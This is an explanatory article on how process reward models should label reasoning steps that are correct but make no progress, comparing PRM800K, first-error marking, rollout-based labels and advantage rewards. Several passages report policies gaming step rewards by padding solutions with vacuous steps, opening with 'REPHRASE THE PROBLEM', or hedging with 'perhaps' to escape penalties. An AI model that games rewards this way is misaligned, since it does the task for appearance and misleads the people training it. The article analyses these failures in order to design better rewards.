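# How reasoning feedback should treat steps that are neither right nor wrong

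## Steps that are valid but do not advance the solution

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually work through a hard question in writing before answering. This text is called a chain of thought or a reasoning trace, and it can run from a few lines to many pages. To grade it, researchers first split it into steps, which are lines, sentences or paragraphs that they can label separately.

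Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer, while process supervision gives feedback on every step. The argument for grading each step is that the quality of steps within a solution can vary widely. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in 1,000 solutions written by the small open model Qwen3-8B, 18.2% of the steps in solutions with a right answer were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in solutions with a wrong answer were correct. Rewarding or penalizing each solution as a whole would reward those wrong steps and penalize those correct ones.

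People cannot grade every line a model writes, so developers train a second model, called a process reward model (PRM), to do it. A PRM reads a problem and a partial solution and scores the latest step, typically with the probability that the step is correct. The best-known training data for PRMs is OpenAI's PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 labels released with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). Human labellers marked steps in model-written mathematics solutions as positive, negative or neutral.

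*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes two broad uses for a process reward model (PRM). One is to choose among solutions when answering. The simplest method, best-of-N, samples N solutions and keeps the one the PRM scores highest. Lightman and colleagues did this with up to 1,860 solutions per problem, without changing the model that wrote them, and the solution their PRM picked was right on 78.2% of 500 test problems. The other use is reinforcement learning, in which the step scores serve as rewards, and training makes the model that writes the reasoning, called the policy, more likely to produce highly rewarded text.

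A flaw in the scores does more damage in reinforcement learning than in best-of-N. A scorer that overrates empty steps sometimes makes best-of-N pick a worse solution from a fixed set, but in reinforcement learning it changes what the policy later writes. Zheng and colleagues warn that policies can exploit step rewards by writing "verbose but vacuous intermediate steps", though the figure they offer in support concerns how much step lengths vary in PRM800K and involves no trained policy.

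Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the main training for most current reasoning models uses an automatic check that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and that most developers add no learned reward model. Most of these models therefore do not learn from step scores, and every step gets the same reward as the answer. When developers add feedback on steps, whether to assign credit more precisely or to shorten the text, they have to decide how to treat a step that is neither a mistake nor an advance.

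### Being correct and being useful

In the Game of 24, a player must make 24 from four numbers using ordinary arithmetic. Given 4, 5, 6 and 7, one solution is 5 + 7 = 12, 12 − 6 = 6, 6 × 4 = 24. A second player who opens with 4 + 5 = 9 has added correctly, but is left with 6, 7 and 9, which cannot make 24. A third player opens by writing "the numbers are 4, 5, 6 and 7", which is also correct but makes no progress. A grader who checks each line only for errors would pass all three openings.

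*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey that uses the first of these solutions as an example, distinguishes validity from utility. A step is valid if it contains no error. It has utility if it contributes to reaching the correct answer, and one reading of utility is progress along a known solution. Neither property guarantees the other. Many solutions reach the right answer through faulty steps. In a test on olympiad-level problems cited in the survey, 51.8% of the solutions with correct final answers contained errors in their steps.

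Progress can also be measured numerically. The value of a partial solution is the probability that the policy, continuing from that point, reaches the correct answer. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it. Writing 5 + 7 = 12 should raise the value, writing 4 + 5 = 9 should lower it, and copying out the numbers should barely change it. The advantage also depends on the policy. Writing 4 + 5 = 9 lowers the value less for a policy that readily abandons a bad start than for one that never backtracks.

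The literature often conflates whether a step is correct with whether it is useful. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a PRM as estimating whether a step is "useful or correct", then gives a formula for the probability that it is correct. Lee and Hockenmaier observe that researchers commonly train a PRM on labels for one property and test it on the other. Lambert is more careful, noting that the usual step labels track whether the step is correct, not necessarily whether the model is on the right path.

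A neutral step, then, is a valid step that makes no clear progress.

### Kinds of step at issue

Several kinds of lines are hard to label as right or wrong. The examples below might appear in a solution to the problem of finding the greatest common factor of 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20) and 200,000.

| Kind of step | Example |
|---|---|
| Restatement | "I need the largest whole number that divides both." |
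| Redundant check | "Multiplying back again, 64 × 3,125 is still 200,000." |
| Plan | "I can use a factor tree to find the prime factors of 200,000." |
| Speculative guess | "Perhaps the answer is just the largest power of ten that divides both." |
| Exploratory attempt, later dropped | "Written out, 20! is 2,432,902,008,176,640,000. Dividing that by hand is slow, so I'll factor instead." |
| Expression of doubt | "I'm not sure I counted the fives correctly." |

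Some of these steps are not strictly neutral. The guess in the table is false (the largest such power is 10,000, and the answer is 40,000), and a dropped attempt may contain errors. The whole solution may depend on a plan, even though the plan states no result that a grader could check.

Researchers who sort reasoning text by function draw similar distinctions. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has separate labels for planning, restatement, assumption and reflection, among others, and pairs of human annotators agreed closely on which to apply. They disagreed most often over whether a line was reasoning or something else. For example, one annotator labeled a sentence proposing to use the midpoint formula as reasoning, and another labeled it as planning. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026), annotators decide whether a step carries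 out the previous one or opens a new angle, and treat words like "perhaps" and "alternatively" as signs of a new angle. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) classifies a step that only restates an earlier result as "other".

Valid steps that do not advance the solution make up a good part of what reasoning models write. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to classify the steps of four models on four sets of mathematics problems. Steps in which the model comments on, checks or revises its own reasoning often approached or exceeded a third of the total, and they were most frequent on the easiest set. The researchers distinguished a "rethink", which changes the strategy, from a "recheck", which tests a result already obtained. About 85–95% of rechecks confirmed the earlier result. Those rechecks were not necessarily all wasted, since nobody knows before running a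 check whether it will pass.

Abandoned attempts raise a different problem, because errors in them may not affect the final answer. Lee and colleagues mapped which steps led to which in 1,260 reasoning traces. Among the reasoning models, 79.6% of the erroneous steps had no connection to the final answer. A PRM that penalizes every error will therefore lower a solution's score for mistakes in attempts that were already abandoned.

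### A guess stated as a guess

"Perhaps the answer is 10,000" and "the answer is 10,000" mention the same wrong number, but only the second is a false statement, and later steps may treat it as established. The first commits its author to very little and invites a check. A grader who looks only at the number will give both the same negative label, and training on those labels won't reward the policy for writing "perhaps".

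Lee and colleagues' scheme reflects this difference. It defines an assumption as a premise marked as not necessarily true, and the validity of the steps that rest on it depends on whether it holds. This matters most in proof by contradiction, where the writer assumes something false in order to refute it, and in working through cases, where most of the cases will turn out not to apply. Together these two patterns accounted for 41.9% of the assumptions in the traces. Lee and colleagues argue that graders should treat errors that follow deliberately from a false assumption differently from ordinary ones.

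In one problem discussed by Lightman and colleagues, a model must find a number whose square leaves remainder 2 when divided by 23. It tries 3, gets 9 and writes that 3 fails, then tries 5, gets 25 and correctly writes that 5 works. The researchers note that guess-and-check is a common place for a model to claim that a guess worked when it did not. A useful label has to distinguish trying 3, which was harmless, from claiming that 3 worked, which would have been an error.

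The same asymmetry appears in instructions for whole answers. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), which tests models on research-level conjectures, tells them that a claimed proof with a gap is "far worse than an honest UNRESOLVED". But if a policy can escape every penalty by writing "perhaps", it has an incentive to write it everywhere.

### A worked example from PRM800K

PRM800K comes with one annotated solution to a problem that asks for the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The problem can be solved by factoring both numbers into primes. The prime factorization of 200,000 is 2⁶ × 5⁵. In 20!, the factors 5, 10, 15 and 20 each contribute one five, so it contains 5⁴, along with 2¹⁸. The greatest common factor is therefore 2⁶ × 5⁴, which is 40,000.

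The model's solution has sixteen steps and ends with 320,000, which cannot be right because no factor of 200,000 is larger than 200,000. The error is in the third line, where the model writes 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴ = 2⁹ × 5⁴, which is 320,000. The model then factors 20! correctly but uses the wrong factorisation of 200,000 for the rest of the solution.

A human labeller rated the lines +1, 0 or −1, where 0 means roughly that a step is correct but makes no progress. The opening line, which restates the problem, got 0. So did the next, which proposes factoring both numbers into primes and looking for the common ones. At the third position the labeller rated five alternative steps:

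| Candidate third step | Rating |
|---|---|
| States the false factorisation outright | −1 |
| Proposes a factor tree and gives the same false factorisation | −1 |
| Proposes a factor tree and stops there | 0 |
| Notes that a factorial is a multiple of every number up to it | 0 |
| Notes that a factorial is divisible by every prime up to it | 0 |

Labelling stopped there, after an error was found. The two factor-tree lines state the same plan, but only the one that goes on to calculate got −1. The seven ratings are five 0s, two −1s and no +1s.

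Suppose a developer can use only two labels and turns each 0 into +1. The false factorisation still has a different label, which is what an error detector needs, but restating the problem now gets the same label as factoring 200,000 correctly. If the policy receives a reward for each step, announcing a factor tree is also safer than building one, because the announcement cannot be wrong. The policy therefore has an incentive to delay the calculation and add more announcements. Something similar happened while OpenAI was collecting the data. In an early phase, solutions continued from a neutral step whenever no positive one was available, and Lightman and colleagues report that the solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made "frustratingly slow progress".

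Turning each 0 into −1 does worse on this example. All seven ratings become negative, so the labels no longer separate a sound plan from a false factorisation. Lightman and colleagues also trained their PRM only on steps up to the first incorrect one. If the 0s counted as errors, the training example would end at the first line and exclude the real mistake two lines later. A policy trained on such labels would learn to start with the calculation. That might do no harm on this problem, but where the right method is not obvious, the policy would be penalised for weighing its options in writing. The labels would not show whether it then planned less or only stopped writing its plans down.

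These are deductions from seven ratings, and a real training run could turn out differently. They do show that neither conversion is innocent.

### What a designer can do with such steps

If such a step counts as right, the scorer detects only errors, but a model can pad its solution without penalty or even raise its score by doing so. Counting the step as wrong encourages shorter solutions but trains the scorer to treat correct text as faulty.

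A designer can also give the step its own label. Lightman and colleagues kept "neutral" as a separate category partly so they could decide later, when computing scores, whether to count those steps as right or wrong. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) uses more categories. In solutions that have already reached the right answer, a language model judge labels each step as useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversion (needless second-guessing of correct work) or an error. The penalty weights are 0.05 for mechanical steps, 0.20 for redundant ones, 0.25 for reversions and 0.40 for errors. Plans and failed attempts have no category of their own, so their penalty depends on which category the judge chooses.

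Leaving neutral steps out of the training data avoids deciding how to score them only during training. Once in use, the scorer will still assign scores to restatements and plans, and nobody will have decided what those scores should be.

The remaining option is to score progress separately from validity. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures the probability the model assigns to the correct answer after each step, and credits a step only if it raises that probability above its previous high. Under this rule, a restatement late in the solution gets no credit, without having to be labeled an error. A failed attempt that rules out a bad method usually gets no credit either, unless the probability rises at that step.

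## How published labelling schemes record such steps

PRM800K dates from 2023, but developers still copy its three ratings of +1, 0 and −1. OpenAI explained the 0 rating in three places, and the explanations do not match, even though 0 looks like the obvious label for a restatement or a plan.

### What a 0 means in PRM800K

In the main text of their paper, Lightman and colleagues call a step positive if it is correct and reasonable, and negative if it is incorrect or unreasonable. They call ambiguous steps neutral, such as those that are subtly misleading, or poor suggestions that are still technically valid. In the appendix, they instead call a step neutral if it is correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify, positive if it also makes progress towards the solution, and negative otherwise.

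The two definitions pick out different steps. Suppose a model solving x² + x = 0, whose solutions are 0 and −1, factors it as x(x + 1) = 0, then writes that if x is not 0, it can divide by x and get x + 1 = 0. That line is true and leads to one of the two solutions, but it makes the case x = 0 easy to forget. It is a good candidate for neutral under the main text's definition because it is subtly misleading. It cannot be neutral under the appendix's definition because it makes progress, so a labeller has to mark it positive if they find it reasonable and negative if they find it unreasonable. A line that only repeats the equation is positive under the main text's definition, because nothing about it is ambiguous, but neutral under the appendix's, because it makes no progress.

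The labellers worked from longer instructions, which OpenAI released with the data. In the version for the second phase, the ratings are called Great, Okay and Bad. An Okay step is correct and fits the context, but it is redundant, stalls or adds nothing. Examples include repeating the problem, offering encouragement and complaining that the problem is hard. The division by x also comes from these instructions. OpenAI accepts either Great or Okay for that step because it causes a little confusion about x = 0. Readers therefore cannot tell from a 0 in the dataset whether a step is empty or slightly misleading.

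A Great step has to be something a smart person might reasonably try. It can qualify even if the approach later fails, as long as the failure was not obvious from the start, because OpenAI wanted the model to learn to recover from failed attempts. These instructions leave more room for exploration than the appendix, which calls for progress. But a labeller who needs pencil and paper to check a step must rate it Bad, even if it is correct. So a −1 does not always mean an error, and a model can get better ratings by spreading a calculation over several lines than by doing it all at once.

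Another example in the instructions is a problem that asks for the last digit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. A model might start by listing powers of 2, whose last digits run 2, 4, 8, 6 and then repeat. OpenAI told labellers to rate the first several lines Great and to switch to Okay somewhere between 2⁶ and 2¹⁰, by which time the model should have noticed the pattern. The line for 2⁹ is as correct as the line for 2² and contains the same kind of calculation, but it adds nothing that the earlier lines haven't already shown. Whether a step is redundant depends on everything before it, and each labeller had to decide where to switch.

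Plans are also hard to place between Okay and Great. OpenAI told labellers to mark a restatement Okay if it neither adds insight nor sets a direction, which implies that a line setting a direction can be Great. But in the annotated problem about 20! and 200,000, a labeller in the same phase gave 0 to the proposal to factor both numbers into primes, even though it sets the direction for the whole solution. One rating is weak evidence, but OpenAI had also told labellers that they need not be completely systematic about such cases.

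### How the labelling went

In the first phase, which produced about 5% of the data, labellers built solutions one step at a time. At each point they rated several candidate steps, and they could write their own only if every candidate was negative. A single correct but empty candidate therefore prevented them from writing a step that moved the solution forward. Since a solution continued from a neutral step whenever no positive one was available, this rule probably contributed to the long runs of neutral steps that frustrated Lightman and colleagues. They also found that the candidates were often repetitive and that labellers spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions.

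For the second phase, OpenAI generated whole solutions in advance, so neutral steps could no longer determine how a solution continued. It ended each task at the first negative step. Stopping there kept the labelling effort close to that of judging whole solutions and simplified the comparison with outcome supervision, since the only extra information in a step-by-step label was the position of the first mistake.

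In the second phase of PRM800K, labellers stopped at the first error, which limits what can be learned from the dataset about steps that do not advance a solution. OpenAI mostly chose solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from its current PRM, and only 13.2% of the solutions in this phase reached the correct answer, compared with 85.1% in the first. Labellers therefore seldom reached the end of a solution. Restatements and plans tend to come early and unnecessary checks late, so PRM800K probably contains far fewer unnecessary checks than restatements.

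The dataset must also contain very few examples of a model repairing its own error, because the task ended once the labeller caught a mistake. The instructions allow a Great rating for a step that points out an earlier mistake, but only if the labeller had missed that mistake. This data therefore gives a PRM little training on the long, self-correcting reasoning that current models write.

### How common neutral labels are, and whether labellers agree on them

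Lightman and colleagues report that 73.1% of the steps were correct but give no separate figure for neutral ones. *Athena* (2025), which trains PRMs for problems that include images, reports that 76% of the labels in PRM800K are good, 12% neutral and 12% bad. The small difference in the share of correct steps may come from filtering, since OpenAI released about 1.09 million labels and trained on about 800,000.

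Neutral labels are thus about as common as bad ones. Turning every 0 into −1 roughly doubles the number of negative examples, and most of the added ones are likely to be true statements. Turning every 0 into +1 changes the balance less, raising the positive share from 76% to 88%. The other two datasets in *Athena*'s comparison have no neutral label, so their creators had already decided, in some form, how to count neutral steps.

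There is less information about whether labellers agreed. Before the second phase, OpenAI gave each candidate labeller 30 test questions and admitted those who matched the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. But the researchers had marked only which steps a labeller could reasonably call incorrect, so a person could pass the test while distinguishing Great from Okay differently from everyone else. Lightman and colleagues publish no agreement figure for that distinction.

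Lack of expertise was probably not the main problem. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, a talk about the project, Lightman (2023) recalled recruiting doctoral students in mathematics and physics who wanted work similar to a teaching assistant's. He described their task as marking each step good or bad and did not mention a third option.

Evidence from a different setting suggests that the judgement is hard. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a PRM for a model that answers questions by searching for documents. A language model, QwQ-32B, labelled the training data, and the researchers measured its agreement with a frontier model using kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that give an answer, 0.52 for searches, and 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the labeller had to decide whether the text provided "new useful information".

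The two labellers' agreement on reasoning steps, measured by kappa, was barely better than chance. The exact figure deserves little weight, because reasoning steps made up only 10% of the comparison and both labellers were models. The researchers also labelled 50 runs themselves and matched QwQ-32B on 84% of steps, but that figure covers all kinds of step, so agreement on reasoning could be low even if agreement on answers and searches was high. They attribute the low kappa to the subjectivity of the question. If they are right, a better labeller would not help much, because the criterion leaves too much to judgement.

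### Marking only the first error

A simpler method does not require annotators to judge whether each step is useful. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) showed annotators a grade-school problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to find the first step with a major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect or if the model would have to undo it to get the right answer. Every step before the first major mistake got the label "correct", and that step and all later ones got "incorrect".

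Marking only the first mistake in a solution takes little effort, because that one judgement labels every step. Uesato and colleagues obtained 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions this way. The method also labels padding by its position, so a restatement is labelled correct if it comes before the first mistake and incorrect if it comes after.

Uesato and colleagues trained their PRM to predict whether the steps so far are all correct, so every step after a mistake is labelled incorrect, whatever it contains. If a developer instead treats the label as a grade for each individual step and rewards every "correct", the model again has an incentive to pad its solutions.

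The part of the definition about undoing a step matters most for exploration. Suppose a model tries a substitution, finds that it leads nowhere and goes back. Because the model had to undo the attempt to reach the answer, an annotator could fairly call it a major mistake, and would then label everything after it "incorrect", including the correct solution. Another annotator could reply that the model only tried the substitution and did not commit to it. The definition does not settle which annotator is right. This question probably came up rarely in 2022, when the solutions averaged about six steps, but it comes up constantly in traces that run for pages.

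Annotators also had difficulty finding errors. Uesato and colleagues excluded both annotators who agreed poorly with others and problems that annotators had flagged as ambiguous, which removed about 20% of the data. Raters still disagreed in the evaluation. For one model, 7.9% of the solutions with correct answers counted as containing a mistake if both raters had to see it, and 31.7% if one rater was enough. Labelling only errors therefore does not guarantee reliable labels, even on children's arithmetic.

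By contrast, Lightman and colleagues gave labellers the final answer but no worked solution, to avoid biasing them towards one path. Labellers who have a worked solution may be quicker to see an unfamiliar approach as a mistake, which would affect exploratory steps most.

The method has remained in use. *AutoPRM* (2024) used it to label training data for its baseline PRMs, with almost the same definition of a significant error, on two sets of mathematics problems and one of common-sense questions. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) still describes the standard training data for a PRM as a set of solutions, each paired with the position of its first erroneous step. A dataset that stores only this position for each solution cannot record a third label.

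Another kind of two-way scheme judges each step by itself. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), the PRM receives a goal, the initial information, the previous steps and the current step, and must answer "true" or "false" to whether the current step is logically correct. Each step in the training data consists of supporting facts, a rule and the conclusion that the rule yields. A step that derives something already known would pass. A plan or an expression of doubt applies no rule and has no conclusion, so it cannot be written in this format. A PRM trained this way is not trained on such steps, so its scores for them on ordinary text depend on how it generalises from other steps.

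### Schemes with a label for steps that do not help

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *PSPO*, kept PRM800K's three ratings but defined them differently. Their labellers worked on short problems about quantities, such as deciding whether one sentence about numbers follows from another. A positive step is correct and contributes to the answer, a neutral step is correct but does not contribute, and a negative step contains an error or is irrelevant to the question.

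The last condition changes how harmless filler is labelled. "Good job!" is Okay under OpenAI's instructions if the tone suits the context, but here it would be negative because it is irrelevant to any question about numbers. It is also hard to tell irrelevant steps from unhelpful ones. A fact about the problem that turns out not to matter could be either, depending on whether the labeller judges it against the topic or the solution.

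About 10% of the rated steps in the six datasets that Li and colleagues labelled were neutral, close to the 12% in PRM800K. The share ranged from 3% to 14% across the datasets. Differences between the problems and between the labellers may each explain some of that spread, but the counts cannot separate the two. To balance the training data, the researchers duplicated neutral and negative steps two or three times, which raised the neutral share to about a quarter.

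The reward for each step was then the process reward model's probability for the positive class. That probability is low whether the model confidently labels a step neutral or negative, so the policy gets roughly the same small reward for a restatement as for an error, even though the data labels them differently.

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, ask about validity and progress separately. Their labeller is a language model, GPT-5.6, which sees a problem, the reasoning so far and one candidate for the next step. It rates the step's validity as valid, minor issue or invalid, and its progress as substantial, moderate, minimal or harmful. Then it combines the two ratings into a single label:

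- A step is positive if it has at most a minor issue and makes substantial progress.
- It is negative if it is invalid or harmful, or if it is clearly repetitive, irrelevant or unproductive.
- Anything else is neutral, including a sound step with only moderate progress.

The definition of substantial progress is unusually broad. It includes deriving a useful result, resolving an uncertainty, introducing a productive strategy, correcting an error and eliminating an important possibility. A good plan can therefore receive a positive label before anyone carries it out, and so can a failed attempt that rules out an important possibility.

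The prompt is less clear about repetition. It describes minimal progress as "mostly repetitive" and treats a step with minimal progress as neutral if it does no harm, but it treats a "clearly repetitive" step as negative. A redundant check could therefore be labelled neutral or negative, depending on how the judge interprets "mostly" and "clearly".

Zhang and colleagues use these labels to steer the policy rather than to train a model. They record the policy's internal activations as it produces positive and negative steps, and compute the difference between the two groups. They then add this difference to the activations when the policy is unsure how to continue, which pushes the next step towards the positive group. They leave neutral steps out of the calculation. The negative group contains both false steps and valid but repetitive ones, so the steering combines two judgements that the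 labeller made separately.

On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the method solved 66.67% of problems from a 2025 student competition within four tries, compared with 53.33% for ordinary sampling. It is unclear how much of this gain came from excluding neutral steps, because the researchers removed four other components in turn to measure their effects but did not do the same for this one.

Two doctoral students also checked the labels, reviewing 100 positive and 100 negative examples but no neutral ones. Both students accepted the label and its justification in 86.5% of cases. They saw the model's label and argument before deciding, and accepting a plausible argument is easier than reaching the same label independently.

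### Models that use tools, and models that correct themselves

When a model can search the web or run code, a failed attempt often provides information. A search with no results shows that the query was wrong or that the document does not exist. Labels for such models need a rule for actions that were sensible when the model took them but turned out badly.

*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) labels a step correct if it is "a reasonable action towards achieving the final answer", and incorrect if it is nonsensical, wrong or not such an action. Under this definition, a sensible search that finds nothing is correct. The dataset has 1,731 step labels and 485 questions that require several tools, such as a calculator, a search engine and a stock price lookup. The model first writes a plan of which tools to call and in what order, and a human checks and corrects the plan before any tool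 runs.

When a step is incorrect, the annotator rewrites it, and the model continues from the corrected version. This keeps each run on course and gives the researchers a bad and a good version of the same step. Because the model never has to recover from an unreasonable step itself, the data include only dead ends that looked reasonable at the time. Annotators can also change an action to "Finish" once the model has enough information to answer, so an extra check at that point counts as a mistake.

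According to the *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)* page for Potato, a program for annotating text, annotators of an agent's work can either mark the first error, as in Uesato and colleagues' method, or rate each step independently. Marking the first error is the default, and the developers recommend it to users who assume that an agent cannot recover from an error. That assumption is a poor fit for an agent that opens the wrong file, notices and opens the right one. If the annotator marks opening the wrong file as the first error, the program labels every later step incorrect, including opening the right file.

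In Potato, independent rating has an optional neutral button for steps such as a redundant file read or a harmless restatement. Potato's developers argue that forcing such steps into either of the other labels would teach a reward model the wrong thing, though they offer no experiment to support this. In their file format, a 0 means that the annotator judged the step neutral if the button is switched on, but that the annotator has not judged the step if it is switched off. Anyone who combines data from both settings will therefore mix neutral judgements with unrated steps.

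Some developers replace the labeller with an estimate of each partial solution's value, made by sampling many continuations. For a policy that writes software tests, *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) labels a step positive if it does not lower the estimated chance of success. The researchers got worse results when they required the chance to rise, and they suggest that the stricter rule excluded useful intermediate steps. Few other studies have changed only the treatment of such steps and measured the effect.

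Labels of this kind overrate false steps when the policy is good at catching its own errors, because many continuations from a false step will still end in the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) calls this "reflection-induced overestimation" and tries to correct for it. First-error labelling has the opposite bias, since it marks down every step after an error even if the error is repaired. Zhang and colleagues' rubric avoids both biases by judging one step at a time, so an error can be labelled negative and the step that corrects it positive.

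### One solution under every scheme

The differences are easiest to see on a single solution. Suppose a problem asks for two whole numbers whose sum is 20 and whose product is 91, and a model writes:

1. "I need two whole numbers that add up to 20 and multiply to 91." (restatement)
2. "I can look for ways to write 91 as a product." (plan)
3. "Perhaps one of the numbers is 9." (flagged guess)
4. "Then the other is 11, but 9 × 11 = 99, so 9 is wrong." (failed attempt)
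5. "91 = 7 × 13, and 7 + 13 = 20, so the numbers are 7 and 13." (useful derivation)
6. "Adding them again, 13 + 7 = 20." (spare check)

The table shows the labels these lines would get under each scheme's written rules. No labeller rated this solution. The signs +, 0 and − mean positive, neutral and negative. In schemes with only two labels, + and − mean correct and incorrect. Where the rules allow either of two labels for a line, the table gives both.

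| Scheme | Restatement | Plan | Flagged guess | Failed attempt | Derivation | Spare check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K, main text | + | + | 0 | + | + | + |
| PRM800K, appendix | 0 | 0 or + | 0 | 0 or + | + | 0 |
| PRM800K, second-phase instructions | 0 | + | 0 or + | + | + | 0 |
| First error, guess read as a possibility | + | + | + | + | + | + |
| First error, guess read as a claim | + | + | − | − | − | − |
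| *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* | + | no format | no format | + | + | + |
| Li and colleagues | 0 | 0 or + | 0 or − | 0 | + | 0 |
| ToolComp | + or − | + | + or − | + or never written | + | − |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0 or − | + | 0 | 0 or + | + | 0 or − |
| SCOPE-RL | mechanical or redundant | no category | no category | no category | useful | redundant |

The schemes nearly agree only on the derivation, and the exception comes from the guess two lines earlier. If an annotator looking for the first error reads "perhaps one of the numbers is 9" as a claim, the claim is false, and everything after it is also labelled incorrect, including the correct answer. If the annotator reads it as only a possibility, the whole solution is labelled correct, which changes four of the six labels.

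Li and colleagues' rules also leave it unclear whether the guess should be negative, because they make a step with a factual inaccuracy negative and do not mention hedges. A negative label under those rules would affect only that step. Under PRM800K's main text, the guess is neutral for another reason. It is a valid suggestion but a weak one, because a quick division shows that 9 is not a factor of 91.

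The failed attempt would be labelled differently under each scheme because the schemes differ on what counts as help. Its arithmetic is right and its conclusion is true, so it would pass a check of validity alone. Li and colleagues ask whether a step helps to reach the answer, but the derivation in line 5 does not use the number 9. Under OpenAI's second-phase instructions, the attempt can be Great because a sensible person might have tried it. For Zhang and colleagues, the label depends on whether 9 was an important possibility to eliminate, which is debatable when there are only a few candidates. In ToolComp, the attempt might never appear, because an annotator who found the guess unreasonable would have rewritten it, and the model would have continued from the new version.

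Almost all the schemes rate the plan well, but for different reasons. The first-error schemes label it correct because it contains no mistake. Zhang and colleagues can credit it as a productive strategy. PRM800K's appendix allows either 0 or +1, depending on whether announcing a method counts as progress. The labeller of the 20! problem evidently thought it did not.

How the restatement and the spare check are labelled depends mainly on whether the scheme covers usefulness. Both pass under schemes that cover only errors. Under most of the others they are neutral, though Zhang and colleagues' rubric can make them negative for repetition. Under ToolComp, the restatement may be a reasonable way to begin, but the annotator would replace the check with "Finish" because the model already has its answer by line 6.

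That last label is fair only because line 5 had already added 7 and 13, which makes the check in line 6 redundant. If line 5 had stopped at 91 = 7 × 13, the addition in line 6 would have been a necessary test of the answer, and nearly every scheme in the table would require a positive rating for it.

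## What different scoring rules do to a step that changes nothing

Human labellers have to decide whether a restatement or an unnecessary check deserves credit. Developers can avoid that decision by sampling continuations from each step and calculating the step's label from the results. The effect of a neutral step's label on the score of the whole solution can also be calculated.

### Labels computed from rollouts

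*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A model called the completer writes N continuations, or rollouts, of the solution from the end of the step. The soft label is the share of rollouts that reach the right answer. The hard label is 1 if any rollout does and 0 otherwise. If three of eight rollouts succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. Wang and colleagues trained their process reward model (PRM) on hard labels, which suited a standard language-model training pipeline, and found that soft labels produced a scorer of about the same quality.

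The soft label estimates the value of the partial solution. Suppose the completer succeeds with probability p from some point in a solution, and the next line restates the problem. If the restatement has no effect on what the completer writes afterwards, the probability is still p. The soft label will then be p on average, and the hard label will be 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Both depend on the text before the restatement and not on the restatement itself, so the same restatement will tend to score higher in a solution that is going well than in one that is going badly.

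First-error labelling also grades padding by its position, but a restatement gets a bad label only if it comes after a mistake. With rollouts, a harmless step can get a bad label just because the problem is hard. If the completer solves a problem once in 20 tries, a harmless opening line gets a soft label of about 0.05. With eight rollouts, its hard label is 0 about two times in three.

Hard labels also become more lenient as N grows. If the completer recovers from a false step one time in ten, that step's chance of a positive label is 34% with four rollouts, 57% with eight and 99.9% with 64. Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps by hand, all from solutions to grade-school word problems. Hard labels agreed with theirs on 86% of steps with four rollouts and on fewer as N rose further, which they attributed to false positives. Soft labels kept moving closer to the human ones. With only 160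 steps, the 86% could be off by about five points.

### Rewarding the change in value

Because a neutral step leaves the value at p, its advantage is p − p, or zero, whatever p happens to be.

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) argues that step rewards should measure the change in value, where value is the chance of success. One example is beam search, in which a program keeps a few partial solutions, samples several next steps for each and retains the highest-scoring results. If the score is value, a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising position can score higher than one that raises it by 0.20 from a poorer position, because the score includes what earlier steps achieved.

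In reinforcement learning, the same confusion rewards padding. If the value is 0.8, a reward equal to the value gives 0.8 for each restatement and 8 for ten, while a reward equal to the advantage gives nothing. Setlur and colleagues found that a policy trained on value began its solutions with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". They note that the two rewards are equivalent in an idealised update that compares every possible next step from the same point, because the gap between value and advantage is then the same for every candidate step. Real training samples only a few steps, so the gap does not reliably cancel.

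The policy's own advantages add nothing to ordinary reinforcement learning, which already computes them from the outcome reward. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress with another model, the prover, and add its advantage to the outcome term. The prover has to be of medium strength. A very weak prover fails and a very strong one succeeds whichever step it starts from, so either would make every step look neutral.

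One way to make a stronger prover is to give the policy K attempts and count a success if any of them is right. Its value is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, which is also the chance of a positive hard label with K rollouts. The table applies this formula to three useful steps.

| Policy's chance of success, before and after the step | Advantage for the policy itself | Advantage with 4 attempts | Advantage with 32 attempts |
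|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.038 | 0.201 |
| 0.05 → 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.158 | 0.159 |
| 0.50 → 0.80 | 0.300 | 0.061 | 0.000 |

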